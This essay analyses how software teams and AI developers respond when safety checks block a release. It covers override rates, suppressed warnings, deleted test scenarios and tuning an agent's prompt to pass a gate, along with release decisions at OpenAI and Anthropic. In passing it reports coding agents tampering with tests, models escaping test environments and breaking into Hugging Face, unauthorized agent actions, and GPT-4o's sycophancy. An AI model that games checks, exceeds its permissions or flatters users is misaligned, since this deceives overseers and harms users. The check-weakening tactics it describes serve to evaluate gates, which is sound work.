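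The largest recent dataset covers checks that were not necessarily blocking. Cynthia, Das and Roy (2026), in *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?*, examined 6,819 merged pull requests that developers wrote with coding agents. They separated core developers, the 20% who had contributed most to their projects, from the rest.

| Checks on merged changes | Core developers | Other developers |
|---|---|---|
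| At least some failed | 16.5% | 20.0% |
| None ran | 11.2% | 19.1% |

In one case, a developer repeatedly told GitHub's Copilot that the tests were failing. After several attempts the main build passed, and the developer accepted the change with two other checks still failing. This developer seems much like the XTech developers who tried to remove a secret before overriding the warning. But the percentages can't be compared with XTech's 51.4%, because they give the share of merged changes with a failure, not the share of failures that developers overrode. Cynthia and colleagues also point out that some of the failures may have been unrelated to the change.

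Developers often use that argument to dismiss a failed build, much as XTech's developers pointed to secrets already in the code. *Is this Build Failure Related to my Patch?* (2026) examined 371 failures that developers had called unrelated to their work. In 35% of cases, the developer gave no further explanation. Some of these judgements were surely right, but an override log full of unexplained entries would do little to show whether the gate or the developer was at fault.

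Many teams do repair failures promptly. Of the 21 projects in *Beyond the YAML File* (2026), 13 fixed failed checks within minutes or hours, six put some of them off, and four ignored or abandoned some. A few projects did more than one of these. One project merged a change that had failed a test coverage check. Ignoring that failure is less serious than overriding a warning about a password, so these projects may well have obeyed their more serious checks.

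*Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) provides a small example of a blocking gate at a financial software startup. During a week when administrators allowed exceptions, about three in ten merges lacked a required approval or a passing check. Once enforcement stayed on, every merge into the main copy of the code had both. Most of the exceptions involved a missing approval rather than a failed test, and the team was dealing with a security emergency at the time, so the rate is weak evidence about ordinary weeks. Still, the example suggests that the number of overrides depends heavily on how easy they are.

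Surveys give higher figures for knowingly accepting risk. *Survey Surfaces Depth of DevSecOps Crisis in the Age of AI* reports on research by Checkmarx, in which three-quarters of respondents said they often or sometimes knowingly released vulnerable code. Most commonly, they believed other controls would limit the risk, while 30% hoped nobody would discover the weakness and 27% had a deadline to meet. Checkmarx sells security scanners, so it benefits from alarming results, and the question covers any release with a known weakness, whether or not a check had blocked it. Still, the reasons are similar to those at XTech, where three of the nine developers who could choose deadlines as a reason did so.

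### Overrides of a blocked agent release

Each reason from XTech has a plausible equivalent at the retailer.

| Reason at XTech | Equivalent at the retailer |
|---|---|
| It was not a real secret | The grading model misread a transcript, and the agent did refuse |
| It was already in the code | The prompt now in use fails the same conversations |
| It protects nothing important | The agent can refund at most £20 |
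| I don't know how to remove it | Nobody can tell which sentence of the prompt caused the failures |
| Removing it now would endanger a deadline | The new prompt has to be live before Monday's sale |
| Removing it would break another team's service | The repair requires a change to a refund tool that the payments team owns |

A false alarm will probably also be the most common reason developers give for overriding a block on an agent, and these claims will be harder to check. A security engineer can often find out whether a password still works, but it may be impossible to tell whether an agent failed two conversations through bad luck, and a developer can sincerely believe that it did.

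The argument that a fault already existed is stronger for agents than for secrets. If the agent's current prompt also lets it give forbidden refunds, blocking the new prompt doesn't protect the retailer, because the old one continues to run. An override could then be reasonable if someone has tested both versions and the new one is no worse. Few teams will have done this by the time of the block, so developers may claim that the fault is old without having checked.

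The difficulty of repair should also matter more for agents. Removing a password is tedious, but the standard method is to keep it in a separate, protected store. No equally dependable method exists for making an agent refuse one more refund request in every 20. Developers at XTech averaged 6.6 pushes to remove a secret, and an agent team might rewrite its prompt as many times without knowing whether the next version will pass.

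Developers will often override a block because they think the risk is low when an agent is still in a pilot or serves only the company's own staff. The retailer's developer might correctly say that a £20 refund is a small loss. But if the agent can also read every customer's order history, someone who can pressure it into giving a refund could also pressure it into revealing other customers' orders. Similarly, a password for a test system can help an attacker reach something more valuable.

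If any developer can override a safety gate by typing a reason, teams will probably override between a quarter and a half of the blocks that remain after reruns. This range is a guess based on XTech's 51%, lowered because agent releases are less frequent and more visible than pushes, and because reruns will already have cleared some false blocks. In at least a quarter of the overrides, the team will probably accept that the blocked behaviour is a real fault. This second prediction would be wrong if independent reviewers examined several companies' override logs and found that nearly all the overridden failures were false blocks.

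The override rate alone can't show whether a team is careless. In the earlier example where 10% of candidates were unsound, a team that overrode every false block and no others would override about 30% of blocks with one test suite and 84% with twenty. To judge the team, someone would have to examine a sample of the overridden failures and decide which were real.

Overrides of agent gates will probably be concentrated too, but counting them by person may reveal little. In a small team, only one or two people may be allowed to override a gate, so they will make every override whatever their attitude to safety. Counting by scenario would be more informative. If the same three refund scenarios account for most overrides, either those test conversations are badly written or the agent has a fault that the team has grown used to.

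## Weakening the check or deploying around it

The retailer's developer could change the gate instead of overriding it, so that 18 refusals out of 20 count as a pass for this prompt and every later one.

Software teams routinely change their checks, often for good reasons. They tell a scanner to ignore a finding, disable a test, lower a threshold, drop difficult cases or make a required check advisory. They also change settings that no check covers. Any of these can make a pipeline pass without improving the product. Researchers have counted suppressed warnings, disabled tests and skipped builds in ordinary software, but apparently no one has published similar counts for agent evaluations.

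### Suppressed warnings

Static analysis tools look for faults in code without running it. Many let developers suppress a warning with a note beside the code or a rule in a settings file. In *Quieting the Static*, Liargkovas, Panourgia and Spinellis (2023) searched 1,425 Java projects for suppressions and classified a sample of each type by reading the code.

| What the suppression hid | Rules in settings files (368) | Notes in the code (340) |
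|---|---|---|
| A mistake by the tool | 17 (5%) | 15 (4%) |
| A warning that fitted the tool's rule but required no change | 250 (68%) | 209 (61%) |
| A real weakness that developers left in place | 101 (27%) | 116 (34%) |

By this count, between two-thirds and three-quarters of the suppressions were justified. The true share is uncertain because the researchers inferred the developers' reasons without asking them. The middle row also includes warnings that were not worth the effort to fix, and a stricter reader might count some of those as neglect.

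False positives seem far more common in *An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), where they make up 34% of the reasons for suppression. Much of the difference probably comes from definitions, since many developers would call a warning that requires no change a false positive. The study also combined open-source Python projects with student coursework. In the Python projects alone, false positives explained 63 of 206 suppressed warnings. In another 100, the developers agreed with the warning but chose not to act on it, usually because they preferred their own coding conventions.

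Hu and colleagues found 7,357 suppressions in 46 Python projects. About 35% concerned conventions such as naming and style, and only 39 suppressions concerned security vulnerabilities. Each finding from a safety gate is more serious, so the share of justified suppressions could be quite different there.

The number of suppressions in a project generally grew over time. Developers removed some within a few months, but others lasted more than eight years. In the ten projects that Hu and colleagues studied closely, 952 of 1,873 suppressions no longer hid any warning, for instance because someone had fixed the code and left the suppression behind. Removal was often accidental. Of 23 commits that removed suppressions, nine did so as part of a larger change, eight removed suppressions that had become useless, and only five followed a fix for the original problem.

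An old suppression can hide a new fault. Hu and colleagues found 59 cases in which a suppression later covered additional warnings, probably unintentionally. One suppression at the top of a file hid three warnings at first and 56 more later. If the retailer set its gate to ignore a refund scenario because the grading model had graded it incorrectly, the gate would also miss a forbidden refund that the agent actually made in that scenario six months later.

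Microsoft (2025) updated its C++ analysis tool to track suppressions and their justifications, so that teams can suppress warnings in a "clear and auditable way". *Add lint warnings for unnecessary warning suppression* (Joelsson, 2025) replies to a proposal for the Java compiler to report suppressions that hide no warnings.

### Disabled tests

Kim, Yang and colleagues, in *How Disabled Tests Manifest in Test Maintainability Challenges?*, tracked 3,017 tests that developers disabled in 15 large Java systems between 2015 and 2020. By the end of that period, developers had re-enabled 30% of the tests and deleted 28%, while 41% were still disabled. Re-enabling took a median of 39 days. The tests still disabled had been off for a median of 793 days, so few can have been waiting for a repair in progress.

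The researchers also looked for the reasons behind more than 300 of these cases. In about 41% of them, developers disabled the test because it failed, usually while they worked on a bug or because the test was flaky. Other developers disabled tests for unfinished features, or tests that needed a lot of resources or manual setup.

Disabling a failing test during a repair makes sense if someone re-enables it afterwards, but developers re-enabled only about three in ten of the tests they had disabled because of failures. Kim and colleagues examined 141 tests that stayed disabled and found that developers had already resolved the underlying issue in 68% of cases, so many of these tests had probably been forgotten.

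A team that removes a scenario from its agent's deployment gate "for now" will therefore probably never restore it. The odds of restoration may be better than in Kim and colleagues' data, because a missing scenario is easier to notice among 50 than a missing test among thousands. This prediction would be wrong if the histories of several gates showed that teams restored most of the scenarios they removed.

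A test can also keep running and passing after it stops checking anything. *RTj* (2019) reports that 23 of 67 popular Java projects had passing tests with assertions (comparisons of an actual result with the expected one) that never ran. The developers probably didn't know. The retailer could have the same problem if its evaluation checks payments only when the agent uses a tool called "refund" and someone renames the tool.

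### Skipped builds and changes outside the pipeline

On Travis CI, developers could skip a build by adding a marker to the commit message. *Which Commits Can Be CI Skipped?* (Abdalkareem, Mujahid and colleagues, 2018) found that only 58 of 392 Java projects had ever done this, and those projects skipped an average of 3% of their commits.

The researchers read 1,813 skipped commits and identified eight reasons for skipping. A simple rule could safely handle five of them, such as changes that affected only documentation, comments or formatting. Their rule would have skipped 18% of commits in the average project, so developers in ordinary projects could have skipped far more builds than they did, with little risk.

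A similar rule could be dangerous for an agent. Teams often keep prompts in plain text files, so a rule meant to skip evaluations for documentation edits might also skip them for prompt edits. A new prompt can change an agent's behaviour as much as new code can, but on GitHub the skipped evaluation would still satisfy the merge requirement.

Other changes never enter the pipeline. An agent's behaviour can depend on live settings, its tools' permissions and the documents it reads. If someone at the retailer edits the refund policy page that the agent consults, the agent may start to pay refunds it used to refuse, even though the edit went through no pull request or evaluation. People usually edit a live page because that is the quickest way to correct it, not to evade the gate. But a developer whose new prompt has just failed might be tempted to put the same instructions somewhere the gate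 does not test.

### Pressure to get a security team's approval

Project histories rarely show whether someone changed a check to get past it. In *False negative*, Ami, Moran and colleagues (2024) interviewed 20 practitioners about security-testing tools and developers who evade them. Some thought code review was adequate protection against such developers. Others had evaded the tools themselves or worked with colleagues who had.

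One participant, who worked in software services, described "extreme pressure" to bypass the tests because the security team would otherwise have withheld its approval. The participant said this had happened once, and also recalled working late at night to fix the problems the tool had flagged, so the team may have fixed some and evaded others. Twenty interviews, some arranged through the researchers' professional contacts, can't show how common this is.

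Nearly all the participants said they would accept more false alarms to miss fewer real vulnerabilities. They also generally opposed letting developers decide which warnings to treat as false positives. One warned that a developer may dismiss a new problem because it looks like an old one. Yet the group included people who had evaded strict checks, so a team's stated attitude to safety is probably a poor guide to what it will do just before a deadline.

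### Good reasons to change a check

Chromium's *On disabling tests* advises developers to disable a test in some circumstances, such as when it is flaky, temporarily broken by another change or unable to run in a particular configuration. A team may also need to suppress many warnings at once when it introduces a new tool to old code. PVS-Studio's *Baselining analysis results (suppressing warnings for existing code)* (2026) describes how to hide all existing warnings so that developers can start with those in new code and return to the old ones later.

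Tests can become obsolete when the product's requirements change. Suppose the retailer extends its refund period from 30 days to 45. A scenario that requires the agent to refuse a refund on day 40 is now wrong, and the gate will penalise the agent for following the policy. However, Kim and colleagues found only five tests in their sample that developers had disabled for being obsolete. More may have become obsolete later, since developers eventually deleted 28% of the disabled tests. Still, when a developer first calls a scenario obsolete on the day it fails, a colleague should check the claim.

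Thresholds can also be wrong from the start. In the student projects that Hu and colleagues studied, a tool's default setting flagged code as too complex at a score of 4, although the limit suggested in the literature is about 10. Many of the suppressions in those projects would have been unnecessary with better settings.

The retailer's threshold is debatable. The gate requires 19 refusals in 20 conversations, so an agent that refuses 95% of forbidden refunds has about a 26% chance of being blocked. Lowering the requirement to 18 would reduce that chance to about 8%, but it would also raise the chance of passing an agent that refuses only 85%, from 18% to 40%. The team could reasonably prefer either threshold, and running more conversations would reduce both kinds of error. It should choose before it knows which threshold would let the current prompt through.

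A check that nobody may change will gradually lose its value. *Barriers to Using Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools* (Wadhams, Izurieta and Reinhold, 2024) reviewed 89 papers and found a recurring pattern in which tools needed continual upkeep and became cumbersome. Some of the papers suggested that developers then used the tools less and less until they no longer served their purpose. If the retailer could not correct its outdated refund scenario, it might have to override the gate for every release, and its developers would get used to ignoring failures.

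### Telling maintenance from weakening

Three facts help distinguish maintaining a check from weakening it: who changed the check, when they changed it relative to a failure, and whether they rescored earlier releases.

An edit to a check deserves more scrutiny when it comes from the person whose release is blocked than from someone with no stake, though a small team may have no one without a stake. The same conflict can arise when a coding agent changes an application and its checks together. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (Soualhi and Suleiman, 2026) examined merged pull requests from mid-2025. About 4.5% of those written by coding agents changed both application code and deployment infrastructure, which includes CI settings. Between 43% and 56% of these merged without outside review, depending on the dataset. The study did not measure how many of the edits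 weakened a check, and many probably added something the new code needed. But some coding agents have tampered with tests, so a person should review such edits.

Timing is a weaker clue. An edit to a check between a failure and a release looks suspicious, but teams usually discover that a check is wrong through a failure. An edit made before anyone has seen the new agent version's score is much easier to trust.

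Rescoring the same version of an agent after a check is changed gives the best evidence of whether the change weakened the check. Suppose a check has 50 scenarios and requires a 90% pass rate. A new version of the agent passes 42 (84%), so the check blocks it. The team decides that four of the eight failed scenarios are unrealistic and deletes them. The same version now passes 42 of 46 (91%), and the team can release it without changing the agent.

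The release currently in use had passed 46 of the original 50, including the four that the team deleted.

| | Original 50 scenarios | Remaining 46 scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Release in use | 46 passes (92%) | 42 passes (91%) |
| New version | 42 passes (84%) | 42 passes (91%) |

The two versions score equally well on the remaining scenarios. On the original set, the new version scores eight points lower, and the entire drop comes from the four scenarios that the team removed. Rescoring the old release only on the new set would therefore hide the problem, so a reviewer needs both versions' scores on both sets.

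The old release passed all four deleted scenarios, so an agent could satisfy them. This suggests that the agent got worse rather than that the scenarios were broken. The evidence isn't conclusive, because four results could differ by chance and a policy change can make a previously correct answer wrong. The team could resolve most of the doubt by rerunning the scenarios several times on both versions and checking them against the current policy.

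The deletion also makes the gate easier to pass in future. Suppose an agent always passes 40 of the original scenarios and passes each of the other ten a quarter of the time, for an average of 85%. It has about an 8% chance of passing the original gate. If the four deleted scenarios are among those ten, its chance rises to 47%.

A reviewer can test a lower threshold by applying it to old scores and asking whether the releases it would have let through were safe. If a team has made a check advisory, the reviewer can count how many later releases went out despite failing it.

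### Tuning the agent to the gate's scenarios

A team can also defeat a gate without editing it, by adjusting the agent until it passes the gate's scenarios. Suppose the retailer's agent wrongly refunded a customer whose parcel arrived one day after the refund period ended. The developer could add a clear rule about late parcels to the prompt, which might improve the agent's behaviour in many conversations. They could instead add an instruction that closely matches the wording of the test. The agent would then pass that test, but might still refund a customer who described the same situation differently.

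Even honest attempts at repair can raise the score by chance. Suppose a developer tries five rewordings of the prompt, and with each of them the agent still refuses only 85% of forbidden refunds. Each version has the same 18% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is

1 − (1 − 0.176)⁵ = 0.62, or 62%.

The logs would show several failed versions followed by one that passed, as they would after a successful repair. The developer might sincerely believe the last rewording had worked.

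The team can check whether the agent has improved by testing the successful prompt on new conversations that weren't used to rewrite it. An agent that is no better than before will probably fail on them, and requiring a pass on both sets would reduce its overall chance of release from 62% to about 11%. This protection weakens if developers read the new conversations after each failure and adjust the prompt again, because the prompt is then tuned to those conversations too. The team would need to keep writing new ones or report only the overall result to the people who edit the prompt, although withholding the details would make real faults harder to repair.

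## Release decisions at AI developers when an evaluation fails

The language model inside the retailer's agent probably came from a large AI developer, which had to decide under its own safety framework whether the model was safe to release. Outsiders know the details of only a few such decisions, mostly from the developers' own accounts.

### What the safety frameworks require

Most tests in safety frameworks measure dangerous skills, such as the ability to carry out a cyberattack, so a high score triggers restrictions. The developer then has to judge whether its safeguards, such as monitoring or limits on who can use the model, reduce the danger enough.

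OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) comes closest to a conventional gate. A model that reaches the "High" level of a dangerous capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development as well. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, who decide and may accept any remaining risk. The board can reverse their decision. OpenAI publishes its findings with major releases.

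The framework also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if another developer releases a dangerous system without similar protections, as *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) reported. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) attaches conditions to this, including a public announcement of any adjustment. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that the sections on safeguards set no level of assurance and therefore commit the company to little. The framework defines how dangerous a model must be to need safeguards, but it lets the people who want to release the model decide whether those safeguards are adequate.

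Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in July 2026, relies even more on judgement. Every three to six months, Anthropic's experts assess the risks of its models and draft a Risk Report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may develop or deploy. They need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board, only if their case depends heavily on the argument that competitors' models pose similar risks.

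Anthropic publishes the reports with some passages removed. It must obtain an outside review if a report covers "highly capable" models and the public version omits information that a safety researcher would need to assess the risk. The reports follow a calendar, so many models come out between reports. Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model that is significantly more capable than its predecessors.

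Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if adequate protections were not ready before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It now promises to delay as needed only when it has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. Anthropic clarified in April that in other circumstances it is free to pause but not obliged to.

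The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the new policy has no gate before deployment. This is largely right, because although the Responsible Scaling Officer must approve relevant releases, no test result automatically blocks that approval. Mowshowitz also worries that a company that never has to prepare for a pause will lose the practical ability to pause.

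Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 2026) uses "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection. When a model reaches one, the company reviews a safety case, a detailed argument that it has reduced the risk to a manageable level. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) explains that these reviews take place before external launches and, for models that could speed up AI research, also before large internal deployments. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, finds the governance section thin and the framework dependent on internal judgement. This makes it harder to tell who at Google could release a model over an objection.

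At all three companies, the people who decide whether a model's safeguards are adequate also want to release models. A developer at XTech, the company with the secret scanner, had to override a visible block. An executive who wants to release a model can instead conclude that its safeguards are adequate. That decision counts as a pass, so no one can calculate an override rate for such decisions, even with full access to the records.

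### A flattering update that no evaluation could block

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and the new version was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company's checks had found before the launch.

| Check | Finding | Role in the decision |
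|---|---|---|
| Automated evaluations of skills and behaviour | Generally good | Supported the launch |
| Safety evaluations | Focused on malicious users and high-stakes topics, with no measure of sycophancy | Could block a launch, but not for this fault |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version | The main reason for the launch |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy | Considered and outweighed |

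OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems, but their work was not part of the release process. The company also had evaluations for hallucination and deception, but these were advisory checks that it used mainly to track progress.

The user trial was weaker evidence than it seemed. The update trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI's user trials measure the same kind of ratings. If users reward flattery, training on their ratings will make the model more flattering, and users will then rate it highly in the trial. OpenAI acknowledges that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and that its trials lacked the right signals. A trial that measured something the company had not trained on, such as whether the model corrected users' mistakes, would have been more informative.

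OpenAI's leaders launched the model on the basis of good measurements, despite some testers' unease. The model had not failed any evaluation that could stop the launch, so the case can't show how OpenAI treats a failed safety gate. It does show that a developer may give favourable measurements more weight than a vague warning, even one from experts. The account is OpenAI's own, but the company had little reason to invent warnings that made its decision look worse.

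The rollout finished on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday, the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to reduce it. On Monday, the company began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then promised to treat behavioural problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the user trials look good. It also began adding sycophancy evaluations to the release process, gave hands-on testing more weight and planned an early test for volunteers. The promise is the most important change, because it would let testers' impressions stop a launch. But impressions have no pass mark, so outsiders would struggle to tell whether OpenAI had kept the promise.

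### Restrictions on Astra after an inconclusive result

OpenAI's handling of Astra is the clearest public example of a developer acting on an unfavourable evaluation. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that this unreleased model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It had come to this conclusion only the night before. A model at that level can, for example, find previously unknown weaknesses in many well-defended systems and develop working attacks on them without human help.

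OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. It also restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring all the model's work as an agent, including during training and evaluation. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model met the Critical threshold. It was the first OpenAI model to do so, and the company made stronger safeguards a condition of its release.

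The first announcement is the most useful for predicting behaviour because OpenAI acted on an inconclusive result. OpenAI could not show that the model was below the threshold, and it counted that doubt against release. A team that treated an inconclusive agent evaluation the same way would hold the release until it had run more tests.

The restrictions allowed work that already met the requirements to continue. Other pressures could also explain OpenAI's caution. In July, it had disclosed that other models had escaped their test environment and broken into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that several senior safety staff had recently left, and that the head of an AI safety nonprofit thought more researchers would have left without a pause. OpenAI might therefore have slowed down that month even without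 the framework's procedure.

OpenAI was also rewriting the framework at the time and said that most of the text dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were theoretical. It still applied the existing threshold to Astra two weeks after announcing the rewrite, so the rewrite did not exempt the model. This matters because changing a check while it is blocking a release is a warning sign in ordinary software.

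### Disputed testing time

Developers can also weaken an evaluation by leaving too little time for it. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to evaluate its latest models, compared with several months for earlier ones. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly through automation, and that it had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

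Both accounts could be true. A computer can run thousands of test conversations at once, so an automated evaluation may be just as thorough when it finishes in a day. People who look for unexpected faults need time to notice something odd and work out its cause. The GPT-4o update came out later the same month with a fault that automated tests had missed and some human testers had partly noticed. That fits the critics' worry, but OpenAI did not attribute the mistake to a lack of time, and more days of testing might not have changed the decision.

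To settle such a dispute, outsiders would need to know how many hours people spent testing, which version of the model they had, and what they found near the end. If testers were still finding serious faults on the last day, the test was probably too short.

### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated progress

Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The company meets this threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at double the normal rate, plausibly because of automation, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling the rate means making two years of normal progress in one year. If capabilities normally improved ninefold each year, they would have to improve 81-fold.

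Measuring a rate of progress takes months, and by then the faster research has already happened. Because the trigger depends on what Anthropic "expects", the company can act earlier, but the forecast comes from people whose own work may have to slow down.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, doubted whether Anthropic had recognised the threshold in time. It had access to a private version of Anthropic's August Risk Report and other internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

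*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three documents in which Anthropic's position changed within days. In an amended prospectus for its stock market listing, the company warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, it stated in the safety report for its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that the model did not meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. On 10 November, it announced in a second amendment that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner points out that the last two statements are compatible, because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research.

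Under the policy, the announcement meant that any heavily redacted Risk Report on the models concerned had to have an outside review. It did not automatically stop anything, and it could have required a delay only if Anthropic had clear evidence that no competitor would soon catch up.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that developers had to slow down enough to get through a dangerous period safely. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January at the earliest and delayed the full internal use of another. It would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build its successors. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI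 models to improve safety* that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

The delay freed people for safety work. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to security, monitoring and similar work, and was moving more than 100 others. According to Amodei, the company found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

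There is only weak evidence that Anthropic crossed a threshold and delayed because its policy required it. Amodei described the delay as a proactive step, and the policy did not prescribe a six-week postponement or a 14-day wait. The company might have taken the same steps without the threshold. Still, the formal announcement probably made it harder for Anthropic to carry on as before, since investors and critics could ask what it had done in response.

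Amodei recommended that the law require a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, at least four times as long as the one Anthropic adopted. The Straits Times linked the shorter period to commercial pressure. The shorter period also fits the policy's distinction between what Anthropic will do alone and what it thinks the whole industry should do. Under either explanation, Anthropic chose a shorter wait than the one it believed was safer when its competitors had not agreed to wait.

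### Repair, harm to outsiders and uncertain faults

These cases suggest several reasons why behaviour at software gates is a poor guide to release decisions. One is that a developer can often fix a failed build in an hour, while a faulty model may need weeks of retraining. OpenAI believes that several changes to GPT-4o, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have combined to cause the sycophancy, so it could not fix the model by deleting one bad line.

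Developers are probably less willing to obey a block when the repair takes a lot of work. Some of XTech's developers left real secrets in place because removing them was too difficult in the time available. But AI companies have options that take less work than retraining. OpenAI restored an old version of GPT-4o, and it put controls around Astra without removing the model's skill at cyberattacks. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring, one of these controls, at about 20%. If that applied to every job, the same servers could do about 17% less work.

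A blocked model is more likely to be released late, with restrictions, than to be retrained or cancelled, but the only evidence for this is two cases at one company. Developers would also have less reason to publicise cancelled models than released ones, so cancellations may be more common than they seem.

Developers are also less likely to obey a failed evaluation when the harm would fall on outsiders, at least at the moment of decision, because the people who approve a model will never meet most of its users. OpenAI reported in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. A fault that seriously harmed one user in 100,000 would affect 5,000 of them, but a small trial would probably miss it. XTech's developers overrode half of their warnings about secrets. The harm in those cases would also have fallen mainly on others, although many of the warnings were false alarms.

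A huge audience can also expose a fault quickly. Users can easily notice flattery and share examples of it, and OpenAI reversed its decision within three days of the full launch. That experience presumably made its leaders more cautious about similar faults. They probably learned much less from it about harms that users don't notice or report, such as slightly worse medical decisions.

Even if a developer never releases a model that fails an evaluation, the model can still cause harm before release. For example, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during testing.

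Uncertainty about whether a fault exists can lead a developer either to restrict a model or to continue work on it. OpenAI had to act on Astra because it could not rule out the danger. Anthropic and its reviewer could look at much of the same evidence and disagree about whether the company's July models had crossed the threshold, and development continued. The burden of proof probably matters more than the amount of uncertainty. Weak evidence leads to restrictions if a company must show that a model is below a threshold, but allows work to continue if someone must show that the model is above it.

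Anthropic has sometimes been more cautious under uncertainty than its rules required. In February 2026, it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold then in force, but it admitted that a crossing was becoming difficult to rule out and that its assessment was more subjective than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for every later model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. However, writing a report is much less burdensome than delaying a model, so this is only modest evidence of how the company would act if doubt could delay a major release.

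### Competitors and public scrutiny

AI developers worry that they will lose their market to a rival if they stop to fix a problem, which rarely happens to software teams that fix a broken build. This worry makes them less likely to obey a block that would set them back. The strongest evidence is in their own rules. OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous system, and Anthropic gave up its unconditional promise to pause because competitors might not pause.

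Developers have acted less competitively in 2026 than those rules suggest. On 14 August, Anthropic stated that its most capable models did not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its latest report. Four days later, OpenAI announced that it was pausing some work anyway. At the start of September, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after two security incidents. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) adds that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work, and that reassigned teams had to meet security criteria before returning to their old jobs.

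Neither company waited for the other to promise a similar pause. One explanation is what Amodei calls a "Race to the Top", in which candidates choose an employer partly for its responsible practices, and rivals copy those practices to avoid losing recruits. His evidence is his own experience of recruitment, and he clearly stands to benefit if people accept the argument. However, the departures from OpenAI's safety teams suggest that staff can harm a company they consider careless by leaving.

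Investors may also tolerate delay better than executives fear. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% after it announced its delays on 30 November. But one day's trading is weak evidence, especially since the company had been listed for less than two weeks and its shares had fallen below their initial price the week before.

Competition seems to shorten pauses more than it prevents them. The pauses whose length is known lasted weeks, and Anthropic's waiting period was a fraction of the one Amodei recommended. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios in August that how long such efforts last would depend on market pressure and on how hard it was to verify a model's alignment internally.

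Public scrutiny should make developers less likely to openly disregard a failed evaluation. Hardly anyone outside XTech could see its overrides, while METR examined Anthropic's internal data and published its disagreement. More than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's offices on the day its shares began trading. Anthropic also made its statement about the threshold in a prospectus, where US law makes companies liable for misleading investors. Scrutiny has limits, though. Anthropic could remove non-public information from METR's review, but METR could disclose the removal.

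California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, which has made it riskier for them to break their own rules. A developer can still change its framework fairly easily, as long as it publishes the new text and its reasons. In May, OpenAI (2026) issued a separate document explaining how its practices align with the California law and the European Union's code of practice.

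Companies often rewrite their rules. Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between February and July 2026. Many of the changes were harmless or made the policy stricter. One gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews. Others made the rules easier to meet. In 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a set of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months. It said the longer interval would avoid rushed, lower-quality testing. That argument is reasonable, but the change also made the next deadline easier to meet.

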